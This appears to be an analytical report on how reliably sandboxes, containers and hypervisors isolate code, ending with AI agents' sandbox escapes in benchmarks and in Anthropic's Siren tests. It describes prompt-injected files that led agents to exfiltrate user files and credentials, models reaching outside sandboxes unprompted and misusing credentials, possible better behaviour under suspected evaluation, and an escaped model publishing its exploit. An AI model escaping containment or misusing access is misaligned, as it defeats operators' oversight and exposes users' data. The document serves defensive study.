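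Google's first *Threat Horizons* report, in November 2021, examined 50 compromised cloud machines. In 48% of them, the cause was a weak or missing password, or an interface that didn't ask for one. Flaws in third-party software accounted for 26%, and Google labelled only 12% as misconfiguration. Counting the password and authentication failures as misconfiguration would raise that share to 60%.

Data from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, appear to contradict the usual claim. Charrier and colleagues write that exploits are the most common way attackers get in across Mandiant's investigations, ahead of stolen credentials and phishing. In Mandiant's report for 2024, exploits accounted for 33% of cases with a known entry route, and stolen credentials for 16%.

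Those figures cover initial access, meaning how an attacker first entered the victim's network, and most have nothing to do with a sandbox. If an intruder exploits a VPN flaw and then uses a stolen password to encrypt every VM, the attack counts as exploitation, even though the password gave access to the hypervisor. Mandiant also sees only the victims who call it. A company whose forgotten Docker server has been mining cryptocurrency is more likely to delete the server than to hire investigators.

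Misconfiguration is plausibly the usual cause when low-effort attacks on containers succeed, but the claim is unproven for isolation failures in general. Testing it would require collecting incidents in which an attacker crossed a boundary around untrusted code and recording whether each crossing needed a software flaw.

### Attackers take the cheapest route

Even a reliable figure would be weak evidence about the strength of containers or hypervisors. Suppose that 10 hosts in every 100 have an open control interface, and that breaking into the other 90 requires an exploit worth $50,000. Criminals who earn a few dollars a day from each machine will attack the 10 and ignore the rest. A study of the victims would find that misconfiguration caused every breach, and its result would be the same if the other 90 hosts were impossible to break into.

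Criminals seem to use few new exploits. Charrier and colleagues attribute nine of 2025's zero-days to groups that were after money, and mention only two in operations that led to ransomware. But when Google pays people to attack properly configured Linux kernels, it regularly receives working exploits.

Some attacks are easier to notice than others, which adds to the bias. A cryptocurrency miner slows the machine and raises the electricity or cloud bill, and ransomware displays a ransom demand. A spy with a hypervisor exploit tries to avoid any such sign of the intrusion.

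An attacker who searches the internet can also skip a well-configured host and try the next one. Code confined on one host has to escape from that host, so badly configured machines elsewhere don't help it. Once the operator has corrected the host's settings, the code can escape only through the flaws that remain.

### SharedRoot in Claude Cowork

The makers of AI agents face the same pressures as other operators. An agent is useful because it can reach files, tools and the network, and each of those connections can be misconfigured in one of the ways listed in the table.

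Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. When it ran locally on a Mac, it ran commands in a Linux VM under Apple's hypervisor, and the user chose a folder for it to work in. On 23 July 2026 the company Accomplish AI disclosed a VM escape it named SharedRoot. Its researcher Oren Yomtov explained in The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026) that Cowork gave the VM read and write access to the Mac's entire file system, though only root in the guest could see it.

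The agent ran as an ordinary user behind a seccomp filter. Unlike Docker's default filter, this one let the agent create user namespaces, which gave it access to networking code in the guest's kernel. A flaw in that code, CVE-2026-46331, let the agent become root in the guest. It could then read and change whatever the Mac's user could, including login keys and cloud credentials. Yomtov's team connected one folder, sent one short message and saw no permission request.

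TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* calls the kernel flaw a zero-day but reports that a fix came out in mid-June, so it was an n-day by the time of the disclosure. Apple's hypervisor did not fail. In a VM that shared only the chosen folder, the same flaw would have given the agent control of a disposable guest but no access to the Mac beyond that folder.

Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no direct fix. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropicの「Claude Cowork」、サンドボックスを突破しMacの機密情報にアクセス可能* (2026), Anthropic reasoned that the flaw was in Linux and that installing the Linux fix would resolve it. That fix does resolve this flaw, but Yomtov described the situation as "structurally one bug behind", because researchers find new ways to become root on Linux several times a year, and each could reopen the route while the whole disk stays shared.

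*How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic's earlier description of the design, states that Cowork mounts the user's folder and a settings folder, and that "nothing else on the host is visible". If Yomtov is right, this was true only for ordinary users in the guest.

The latest version of Cowork runs in the cloud by default. According to Anthropic's *Using Cowork safely*, each cloud session gets a temporary environment that can't reach the user's own network. The Hacker News reports that people who choose to run Cowork locally remain exposed. Accomplish AI's figure of 500,000 affected users is its own estimate of how many people ran local sessions, and nobody has confirmed an attack. The security company SOCRadar notes that the researchers demonstrated the escape on their own Mac.

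An earlier dispute over the Windows version of Cowork ended in much the same way. The security company Armadin showed that a program on the host could run commands as root in Cowork's VM and replace the list of permitted websites with one that allowed every site. Armadin reported this on 20 March, and Anthropic replied four days later that it did not qualify as a security issue because the attacker must already be running code on the host (SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) gives both dates). As far as escapes go, Anthropic has the stronger argument, since such an attacker starts outside the VM. The finding still matters to companies, because security software on the host can't monitor activity inside the VM, so malware could hide there.

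### Writable folders and approved websites

Coding agents need to write to the user's project folder, and other programs trust the files there. In July 2026 the company Pillar Security published flaws of this kind in Cursor, OpenAI's Codex CLI and two Google products. *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) explains the Cursor case, CVE-2026-48124. The agent, still inside its sandbox, wrote a command into a configuration file. When the agent finished its turn, Cursor read the file and ran the command outside the sandbox.

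Claude Code has had the same problem. Its sandbox protected a settings file from changes only if the file already existed when the program started, according to Vulners' *CVE-2026-25725*. If it didn't, the confined code could create it, because the folder was writable. A later flaw, in a feature for working on several copies of a project at once, let an attacker overwrite files in the user's home directory and run code outside the sandbox. The attack depended on the user downloading a malicious project with hidden instructions for the agent, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026).

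Restricting network access takes more than a list of safe websites. Cowork could always contact Anthropic's servers because it needs them to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder, containing instructions and an attacker's access key, could make the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy that checked outgoing traffic let the files through because they were going to an approved address. The proxy now rejects any request to Anthropic's servers that doesn't carry the session's own token. Misconfigured network access also let Claude models reach real companies' systems during tests in 2026.

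Anthropic concludes that established hypervisors, system-call filters and container software held up across its products, while the parts it built around them failed. Its incidents support the conclusion about its own parts. The conclusion about the established software is subject to the selection effect, because an attacker who can send files out through an approved address doesn't need to attack the hypervisor.

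Asking the user to approve each risky action is a weak substitute for correct settings. Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of the requests they saw. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but told it to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic thinks only the environment could have stopped this, by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach or blocking the transfer.

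## What can vulnerability statistics say about the reliability of isolation?

Vulnerability statistics show that skilled attackers keep finding new flaws in widely used software, and roughly what buyers will pay for those flaws. They don't measure how often isolation fails, because the main counts combine escapes with other attacks, include only detected attacks, and leave out failed attempts.

### Google's count of zero-days

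Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 100 zero-days used in real attacks in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Enterprise products, such as firewalls and VPNs, accounted for 43 of the 90, a count that Charrier and colleagues call an all-time high.

The group gives no separate figure for isolation software, but the cases described earlier set a minimum. The five browser sandbox escapes and the three VMware flaws of 2025 make up eight of the 90 zero-days, or about 9%. The real share is probably higher, because 39 of the 90 were in operating systems, and it isn't public how many of those flaws attackers used to escape isolation.

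The totals also depend on who is looking for exploits. In *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023*, Stone and Sadowski (2024) counted 97 zero-days exploited that year, a figure Google later raised to 100. They gave 106 for 2021, yet Charrier and colleagues treat 2023 as the record year, so the two reviews can't be using the same series. Google's teams discovered 29 of the 97. More investigators could raise the count even if attackers did nothing new.

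Some products are also harder to monitor than others. Charrier and colleagues counted 14 zero-days in edge devices (machines such as VPN servers, where a company's network meets the internet), but they think this is an undercount because most such devices can't run security monitoring software. Hypervisors have a similar problem, since software inside a guest can't detect an attacker on the host.

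### How long a secret flaw survives

Google's lists contain flaws that are no longer secret. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research organisation, instead used records from a group that develops exploits privately. The records covered more than 200 exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016.

The exploits and their underlying flaws stayed undisclosed for an average of 6.9 years after discovery. A quarter became public within a year and a half, and another quarter remained undisclosed for more than nine and a half years. After finding a flaw, the group took a median of 22 days to write a working exploit.

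Ablon and Bogart also estimated that outsiders find and publish about 5.7% of a secret stock of flaws in a year. A group with 20 such flaws would lose about one a year. A study published the same year by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated a much higher rediscovery rate, 15% to 20%, from flaws reported to the developers of browsers and other open-source software.

Both estimates could be right for their own data. People who report flaws for a reward often search the same products with the same tools, while a private group has reason to prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find. RAND's figure is probably more accurate for a spy agency's collection, but it comes from a single group and predates AI tools that can search code for flaws.

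A low rediscovery rate means bug bounties remove an attacker's exploits slowly. A hypervisor with no published escape this year may still have an escape vulnerability that somebody found in 2020 and has kept secret.

### From a flaw's introduction to the last unpatched host

The number of people who can exploit a flaw tends to grow until operators install the fix. Operators are often slow to do so, even when attackers are known to use the flaw. They took a median of 87 days to patch such flaws, according to a report by the credit-rating company Moody's, described in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026).

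| Stage | Who can exploit the flaw | Example of its length |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has noticed the flaw | Nobody | Up to 16 years for Januscape, if nobody found it earlier |
| Someone has found it and kept it secret | The finder and any customers | 6.9 years on average in RAND's data |
| The developer knows but has not released a fix | The finder and anyone who found it separately | About a month for Gulizia's flaw in Chrome |
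| A fix is public but products have not adopted it | Anyone who can work out the flaw from the fix | Zero to more than 471 days in five agent sandboxes |
| Operators have not installed the fixed product | Anyone who can write or obtain an exploit | A median of 87 days for flaws under attack |
| A few forgotten hosts remain | Almost anyone | More than two years for runc on Azure |

The patch gap starts at the fourth stage. To fix a flaw in a host's kernel, the operator usually has to restart the machine, which means stopping or moving every VM on it, or patch the kernel while it runs.

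The KVM flaws of 2026 show how these delays add up. Linux developers released the fix for Januscape on 4 July and published the one for Zapscape on 21 July. If an operator took 87 days to apply each fix, any of its Intel or AMD hosts that allowed nested virtualisation would have had at least one publicly known, unpatched KVM flaw from 4 July until 16 October, more than three months.

AI tools may let attackers exploit a flaw before its fix is public. Open-source developers often discuss a serious flaw privately while they prepare a fix, and outsiders may hear that something is wrong. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy, who knew only "roughly what it was about" when his AI agents found one such flaw, and who could have exploited it well before the patch came out. This is one developer's experience, but it suggests that keeping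 the details secret protects users less than it used to.

### How quickly attackers exploit a flaw

Published figures for the time from disclosure to exploitation range from minus seven days to 80 days, because they measure different things.

| Source of the data | Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Mandiant | Mean time from patch to exploitation | 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 | −7 days in 2025 |
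| VulnCheck | Median time from a flaw's CVE entry to evidence of exploitation | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in the first half of 2026 |
| Rapid7 | Median time from publication to the US government's list of exploited flaws | 8.5 days in 2024 | 5 days in 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Share of exploitation that starts within a week of disclosure | Not given | 71% in the third quarter of 2026 |

The first series appears in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, concludes from the mean of −7 days that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists. The mean alone doesn't show that. If attackers exploited nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it, the mean would also be −7 days, although only one of the ten was a zero-day.

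VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, has more direct data on this. Garrity (2026) reports in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that attackers had exploited 23% of the flaws in VulnCheck's data on or before the day the CVE entry appeared, down from 29% in 2025. Even some of those were n-days. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that developers sometimes announce a flaw before attacks begin but publish its CVE entry only afterwards (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026).

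VulnCheck's median is long because its list includes old flaws that attackers have only recently started using. Rapid7's median, which is based on the US government's shorter list, fell from 8.5 to 5 days, according to *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). The 71% figure comes from *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026).

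These figures all exclude the great majority of flaws, which nobody is known to have exploited. They show how quickly attackers exploit the flaws they choose. They are also weak evidence about hypervisors in particular, because a third of the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's data for early 2026 were in software for managing websites. Attackers had the VMware exploit chain before a fix existed, but nobody has reported an attack using any of Kim's three KVM flaws.

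### Exploit prices as a measure of difficulty

A high price can mean that an exploit is hard to develop, that buyers badly want it, or both. Bug bounties compete with brokers such as Crowdfense and Zerodium, which have bought exploits to resell to governments that want them kept secret. The broker prices below come from a list TechCrunch reported in April 2024 and an offer Zerodium made in March 2019.

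| Target | Top reward for disclosing the flaw | Top price from a broker |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | $250,000 from Google | $3 million from Crowdfense |
| iPhone | $2 million from Apple, before bonuses | $7 million from Crowdfense |
| VMware ESXi | $200,000 at Pwn2Own, with the cross-tenant bonus | $500,000 from Zerodium |
| Microsoft Hyper-V | $250,000 from Microsoft | $500,000 from Zerodium |

On these figures an iPhone exploit costs 14 times as much as a hypervisor escape, but prices reflect demand as well as difficulty, so the iPhone isn't necessarily 14 times harder to break. A phone holds its owner's messages, location and microphone, and governments will pay a great deal for access to them. A hypervisor escape is useful only to someone who already controls a guest. The prices are also five years apart, and the targets call for different kinds of exploit.

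Supply also affects prices. In May 2020 Zerodium announced that it would stop buying several kinds of iPhone exploit, including Safari sandbox escapes, for two or three months because researchers had sent it so many. This is some evidence that such exploits were easier to find at the time than one would expect from their usual price.

Software makers set their rewards according to their budgets. Google's top rewards for Chrome and KVM and Microsoft's for Hyper-V are all $250,000, more likely because it is a convenient round number than because the three are equally strong. Brokers have to offer more, partly because they want the seller's silence and often a complete, reliable exploit chain. Advertised prices are also maximums, and many sellers receive less.

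An accepted payment is better evidence than an offer. The $200,000 prize paid for an ESXi exploit shows that at least one researcher was willing to do the work for a chance at that sum, although contestants also compete for reputation and may spend more than they win. Many criminal groups and most governments could afford that amount.

### What a contest measures

Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 paid $1,298,250 for 47 zero-days, an average of about $27,600 each. The prize total was 20% higher than the year before, according to *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, Day Three* (Paganini, 2026). Eight attempts failed.

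The contest measures whether a prepared team can succeed, so the small number of failures can't show how often an arbitrary attacker would. Teams prepare for weeks or months and normally enter only if they have a working exploit. Suppose that 1,000 people study a hypervisor, two of them find an escape, and one of the two exploits fails on stage. The contest's success rate would be 50%, though only two people in 1,000 found an escape.

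As with ESXi, one contestant broke into Microsoft's SharePoint soon after another had failed. Stephen Fewer of Rapid7 failed on the second day, and a member of DEVCORE succeeded on the third using two bugs.

When contestants break into a product in consecutive years, as they did with ESXi in 2025 and 2026, it probably has an exploitable flaw unknown to its maker most of the time. The contest can't show how many other such flaws the product has. Some entries in Berlin relied partly on flaws that were already known, which suggests that people who study popular targets often find the same ones. But this overlap can't be used to estimate the total, because contestants choose similar targets and look for similar mistakes.

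### What follows from detecting no escapes

When nobody has ever seen an escape from a sandbox, statistics can put a limit on how reliable an operator can claim it is on that evidence.

Suppose that escapes happen independently at a constant average rate of r per system per year. Over n system-years (one system running for n years, or n independent systems running for one year), the expected number of escapes is rn. If the operator detects every escape, the probability of seeing none is e^(−rn). The largest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing none satisfies

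e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

With no detected escapes in ten system-years, the 95% upper bound on the rate of detected escapes is still 0.3 a year, or about one every three years.

If the operator detects only a fraction d of escapes, the expected number of detected ones is rnd, and the bound on the true rate becomes 3/(nd). For n = 10 and d = 0.1, the bound is three escapes a year. Ten years without a detected escape are thus compatible with about 30 actual escapes. Lowering the bound to one escape per century with the same detection rate would require 3,000 system-years without a detected escape.

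A large company could collect 3,000 system-years in a year by running 3,000 servers, but those system-years wouldn't be independent. If all the servers run the same hypervisor, one secret flaw exposes them all, and they may go without a breach only because nobody has used it yet. The calculation also assumes that future attackers will try as hard as past ones did. If few people attacked the servers during the years without a breach, the result is very weak evidence of how well they would hold against a determined attacker.

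The value of d is the biggest unknown. Kutscher reports that companies themselves first noticed 52% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025. In espionage cases, the intruder had typically been there for 122 days before anyone noticed. We can't calculate d from either figure, because Mandiant can investigate only the intrusions that someone notices. Some intruders stayed for nearly 400 days, and because many companies delete their logs after 90, the evidence of how they got in was gone.

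The value of d is probably lowest for the escapes that matter most, because skilled attackers take care to hide them.

### How AI is changing the numbers in 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. The number of flaws published each month rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. The group recorded 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Only 0.23% of the flaws published in 2026 are known to have been used in attacks.

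Most of the growth in exploited flaws was in n-days. Exploited flaws rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18, and zero-days from eight to 11 (Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, 2026). By subtraction, n-days rose from about 2.5 to seven. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study patches and turn them into exploits. The rise in zero-days is less certain, because August alone had 22. Without August, the average would be between nine and ten, only a little above 2025.

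Other counts show less change. Garrity found that about 200 flaws were attacked within a month of publication in the first half of 2026, almost the same number as in earlier half-years. Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* (2026) reported that the number of published flaws had grown 49% by the end of June and the number of exploited ones 13%. Both counts stop before August, and attacks are often discovered months after a flaw is published, so these figures may rise.

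Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam offers two explanations for the modest rise in zero-days in ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). Either AI isn't yet good at finding important new flaws, or attackers are finding many of them unnoticed. He thinks the second is less likely because so many researchers are using AI to look for the same flaws. His argument depends on researchers and attackers finding the same flaws, which seems to be uncommon, judging by RAND's data. The ESXi toolkit also apparently stayed hidden for over a year, so it is too early to rule out the second explanation.

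Criminals have probably used AI to find a zero-day at least once. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check at login, in a widely used tool for administering computers over the web. Several criminal groups planned to use the script on a large scale. Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped to find the flaw and write the exploit, partly because the script contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google's warning to the tool's developers may have prevented the attack. The criminals' mistakes probably also hindered it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

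The exploit, which still required a valid password, relied on a logic error in which the developer had written an exception that trusted something it shouldn't. Google's researchers say AI models are good at finding such errors, while traditional testing tools mostly look for crashes. This exploit had nothing to do with escaping a sandbox, but attackers have used logic errors to escape from Chrome, and researchers have used them to escape from runc. A tool that finds them easily would therefore be useful against isolation software too.

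Of the 1,061 published flaws that Garrity traced to AI-assisted discovery, attackers are known to have exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws. He concludes that AI discovery has been "overhyped" and is more likely to help defenders for now. The low share is reassuring about flaws that defenders publish, but it doesn't include flaws that attackers have found and kept secret.

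Defenders benefit only when operators install the fixes. After an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, one group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more did so within a week. An operator who took 87 days to install the fix, Moody's median, would have been exposed to all six groups for about 80 days.

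## How well do AI agents break out in controlled tests?

AI agents often succeed when researchers tell them to escape from a container with a known flaw. In 2026, one model escaped at least once from every container in a public test, but the test didn't cover hypervisors or properly configured and patched containers. Anthropic's recent models reach outside a weakened sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases even when nobody tells them to escape, though they seldom misuse what they find.

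An agent escapes only if its sandbox has a flaw within reach, the agent can find and exploit that flaw, and it tries to. To test ability, researchers plant a flaw and tell the agent to get out. To test inclination, they make the flaw easy to exploit and record whether the agent exploits it without being asked.

### Eighteen containers with planted flaws

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and the University of Oxford built SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tasks. In each one, Marchand and colleagues tell an agent to escape a container and read a file on the VM around it, without saying which weakness they planted. The instructions describe the work as authorised security research and permit anything necessary, which removes one reason a model might hold back.

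One security expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 for difficulty, and two others rated them independently and mostly agreed. The table shows the results for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest models in the first round.

| Level | Tasks | Example of the weakness | Estimated time for a professional | Success rate of each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | A privileged container | Under 10 minutes | High |
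| 2 | 3 | A Kubernetes account with too many rights | 10 to 30 minutes | High |
| 3 | 7 | Dirty Pipe, or the runc flaws of 2019 and 2024 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 40% |
| 4 | 2 | A Kubernetes flaw that exposes services on the host | 30 minutes to 1 hour | 0% |
| 5 | 3 | A flaw in an old Linux kernel that takes several steps to exploit | 1 to 2 hours | 0% |

Marchand and colleagues gave nine models five runs at each task. Each run could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and many cost about a dollar. Success rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in tokens.

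The zeros are limited evidence that the models can't do the five hardest tasks, because each model made at most 25 attempts at them. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 25 failures would still be consistent with a chance of up to about 11%. The researchers also warn that a model that fails at one token budget might succeed at a larger one.

GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of its runs, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that further training may have weakened the newer model's skills. But GPT-5.2 refused some tasks at the start, and in 92% of its failures it stopped before it ran out of tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 never gave up early. Part of the gap between the two GPT models may therefore reflect willingness to do the tasks, even though the test was meant to measure ability.

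The researchers also repeated the tasks with a hint that named the planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.5 then solved about twice as many of the hard tasks, so finding the flaw had been a large part of the difficulty. GPT-5 hardly improved, perhaps because the hint made it explore less.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the crashed sandboxes

Within two months of publishing these results, Marchand and colleagues tested several new models and raised the limit to 100 million tokens a run, 40 times the original. Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once, including the five that no earlier model had solved.

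The revised paper compares this 100% with 56% for Claude Opus 4.5, but the two figures measure different things. The 100% counts tasks that Mythos Preview solved at least once in five runs, while the 56% counts individual runs. Mythos Preview failed in 14 of its 90 runs, which gives a success rate of 84% by the same measure. (The first round's results put Opus 4.5 at 49%, and errors had interrupted 13 of its runs, which may explain the difference.)

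The larger budget probably explains some of the improvement, but it can't explain all of it, because other new models had the same budget and failed about twice as often as Mythos Preview.

| Model | Failed runs, out of 90 | Failed runs in which the agent broke its sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 |

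In many of the failures, an exploit crashed the sandbox and left the agent unable to run more commands. This happened 75 times across all the new models. In 18 of those cases the entire VM stopped responding, usually after an attack on the kernel. In the others, the agent broke the container or the software that managed it.

The researchers count a crash as a failed escape because, in a real system, it would end the attempt and might alert the operator. That is reasonable if somebody investigates crashes. But if the operator's software automatically restarts a broken container, the agent would get another attempt, and Mythos Preview seldom needed many attempts.

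### Routes that the researchers had not planned

During the benchmark's development, models found four unintended ways to reach the file. In two, the agent logged in to the outer VM over the network, once by guessing a default password and once with a publicly known key that the set-up had not replaced. In the other two, the agent ignored the flaw that the task was meant to test and exploited an easier one in the same old kernel. The researchers closed all four routes.

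The default password and the public key were ordinary misconfigurations, made by security researchers who were building an escape test and had good reason to look for them. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* presents this as a sign of how easily such gaps get into container set-ups. A less careful or more hurried operator will probably leave some too.

### What SandboxEscapeBench leaves out

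All 18 tasks use published weaknesses with known exploits. The newest CVE dates from 2024, and two of the hardest tasks run on versions of Linux from 2016. A model may have seen the exploits during training and only need to adapt them. AISI confirms that every successful breakout in the first round used a flaw that was already public. It also keeps a private set of tasks to help detect whether models are remembering the public ones.

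SandboxEscapeBench excludes hypervisor escapes, attacks through hardware, and attempts to persuade the people in charge. Nobody monitors the agent while it works, so it doesn't need to hide. The results are therefore a good guide to how a capable agent performs when told to attack an outdated or badly configured container. An agent would need to find a new flaw to escape a fully updated and well-configured container, and the benchmark doesn't test whether it could.

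There is less public evidence on how agents fare against microVMs, apart from OpenAI's October 2026 test of its own microVM isolation, in which agents passed data between separate sandboxes.

### Can a model find and exploit a new flaw?

Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview cover what SandboxEscapeBench omits. Carlini and colleagues report that the model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. In one case it chained four browser flaws to escape both the renderer's sandbox and the operating system's. Previously, only well-resourced attackers and the best contest teams were known to build such chains.

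Anthropic also measured how reliably its models could write working exploits for known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which Claude Opus 4.6 had found and Mozilla had since fixed. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The 181 were successful attempts, not separate flaws. The exploits worked in the JavaScript shell, a program that runs the engine without the rest of the browser, so the model did not have to get past Firefox's sandbox.

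A small company could afford this kind of search. Anthropic spent under $20,000 using Mythos Preview to run about a thousand searches of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The searches turned up a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash the machine, along with several dozen other findings. Mythos Preview has been less successful against virtualisation software, and could not exploit the flaw it found in a virtual machine monitor.

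Two academic benchmarks published by May 2026 allow a closer comparison between models. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, ExploitBench, which contains 41 since-patched flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Each model receives the vulnerable version and the patch, much as an attacker does during the patch gap, and a program scores its exploit. Mythos Preview ran code of its choosing in the V8 process for 21 of the 41 flaws. In Chrome, this would give an attacker control of the renderer, outside the V8 sandbox but still inside the renderer's own sandbox. No other model did this in the same set-up, although one did so for two flaws with custom software.

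Memorization probably doesn't explain all of these successes. For one of the V8 flaws, Mythos Preview built a more reliable exploit than any published one. It used an approach that Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's developers, had discussed with another researcher, and that both had dismissed as too complex.

The other benchmark, ExploitGym, covers 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other open-source software. Given two hours per task, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 in 15. Mythos Preview completed another 69 tasks through unintended flaws, as the models in SandboxEscapeBench also did. The models started with an input that triggered the flaw, and defences such as the V8 sandbox were switched off, so exploitation was easier than it would be in practice. Only Mythos Preview and one other tested model could often write kernel exploits, which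 an agent needs to escape a well-configured container.

Cheng and colleagues expected in May that models with similar abilities would be widely available within six to twelve months.

### Which results outsiders can check

Anthropic sells the models it tested, and it benefits commercially if they are seen as exceptionally capable. Outsiders can confirm some of the results more fully than others.

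| Result | Who ran the tests | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Every task in SandboxEscapeBench solved | AISI and Oxford | The public tasks, by running them on any model they can use |
| Code execution on 21 of 41 V8 flaws | Anthropic | The benchmark's developers verified the results and transcripts |
| 157 successes in ExploitGym | Anthropic | The benchmark's method, which its developers have published |
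| 181 Firefox exploits | Anthropic | The flaws that Mozilla fixed, but not the count of successful attempts |
| Browser chain with four flaws | Anthropic | Very little, because the April announcement names neither the browser nor the flaws |

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that some of their claims are hard to verify. Over 99% of the flaws they had found were still unpatched in April, so publishing details would have helped attackers. The browser chain is the most relevant of these results to sandbox escapes and the hardest to confirm. It is plausible because the independently checked V8 results show that the same model can do much of what such a chain requires.

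### What agents do when nobody asks them to escape

In another test before Mythos Preview's release, a simulated user told the model to try to escape from a restricted environment, according to Futurism's report on Anthropic's system card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that the model developed an exploit to reach the internet, sent a message to the researcher in charge and published details of what it had done. Anthropic says this was an earlier version of the model. Because the user had asked for the escape, it is evidence of ability. Publishing the details raises the question of what else an agent will do once it is outside.

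Anthropic built a test called Siren to study whether agents escape without being told to. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) explains that the test gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and leaves something outside that would help finish the task. Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 sandboxes, according to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026). The sandboxes range from light process isolation to full VMs. Each has a misconfiguration or a published flaw that is easy to find, so a lack of skill should rarely stop the model from escaping.

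The tasks are ordinary system administration, and the model can't complete some of them without leaving the sandbox. The lure outside may be a file, a login credential or an imitation of the internet. The instructions may include a note of urgency or a request for a thorough search, but never permission to leave. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the weak one to prevent real harm.

Siren distinguishes looking outside the sandbox from using the lure, and counts an action as "misaligned use" only if no reasonable reading of the task would allow it. In a typical case, described in Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, the model reads a credential outside the sandbox and uses it to run a command, after concluding that the task permits this.

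Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 looked or tried to look outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Misaligned use was much rarer, at 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. The lowest figures cover only the most serious behaviour, as 杨 (2026) points out in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, though some press coverage treats them as the rate at which agents escape. The 21% to 32% range matters more to an operator who needs the boundary to hold, because data can be exposed as soon as an agent reads it.

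Anthropic can't fully explain the fall in misuse. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), Oscar O'Rahilly told Wired that extra training against crossing boundaries could be a main reason. But Infobae reports that Anthropic doesn't think this training is enough to explain Mythos 5.2's behavior.

The newer models may also be more careful because they recognise the test. Clubic reports that they suspected an evaluation in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models. Anthropic doesn't know whether suspicion makes the models more careful or whether the same training produces both. If suspicion is the cause, the models may misbehave more often in real work that doesn't resemble a test. An agent that wanted to escape for its own reasons would also have a motive to behave well whenever it suspected a test.

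Other features of Siren could make misuse look more common than it is in practice. Its scenarios are designed to tempt the model, every sandbox is easy to escape, and the tests omit the safeguards in Anthropic's products. The company says the percentages don't estimate how often agents misbehave in real use.

### Telling the agent where the boundary is

The models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when Anthropic described it to them and gave them six simple rules, such as not using credentials unrelated to the task. With these instructions, the recent models reached outside in about 2% of scenarios or fewer. Mythos 5 still did so in nearly a quarter, which implies a rate of roughly three quarters or more without the instructions.

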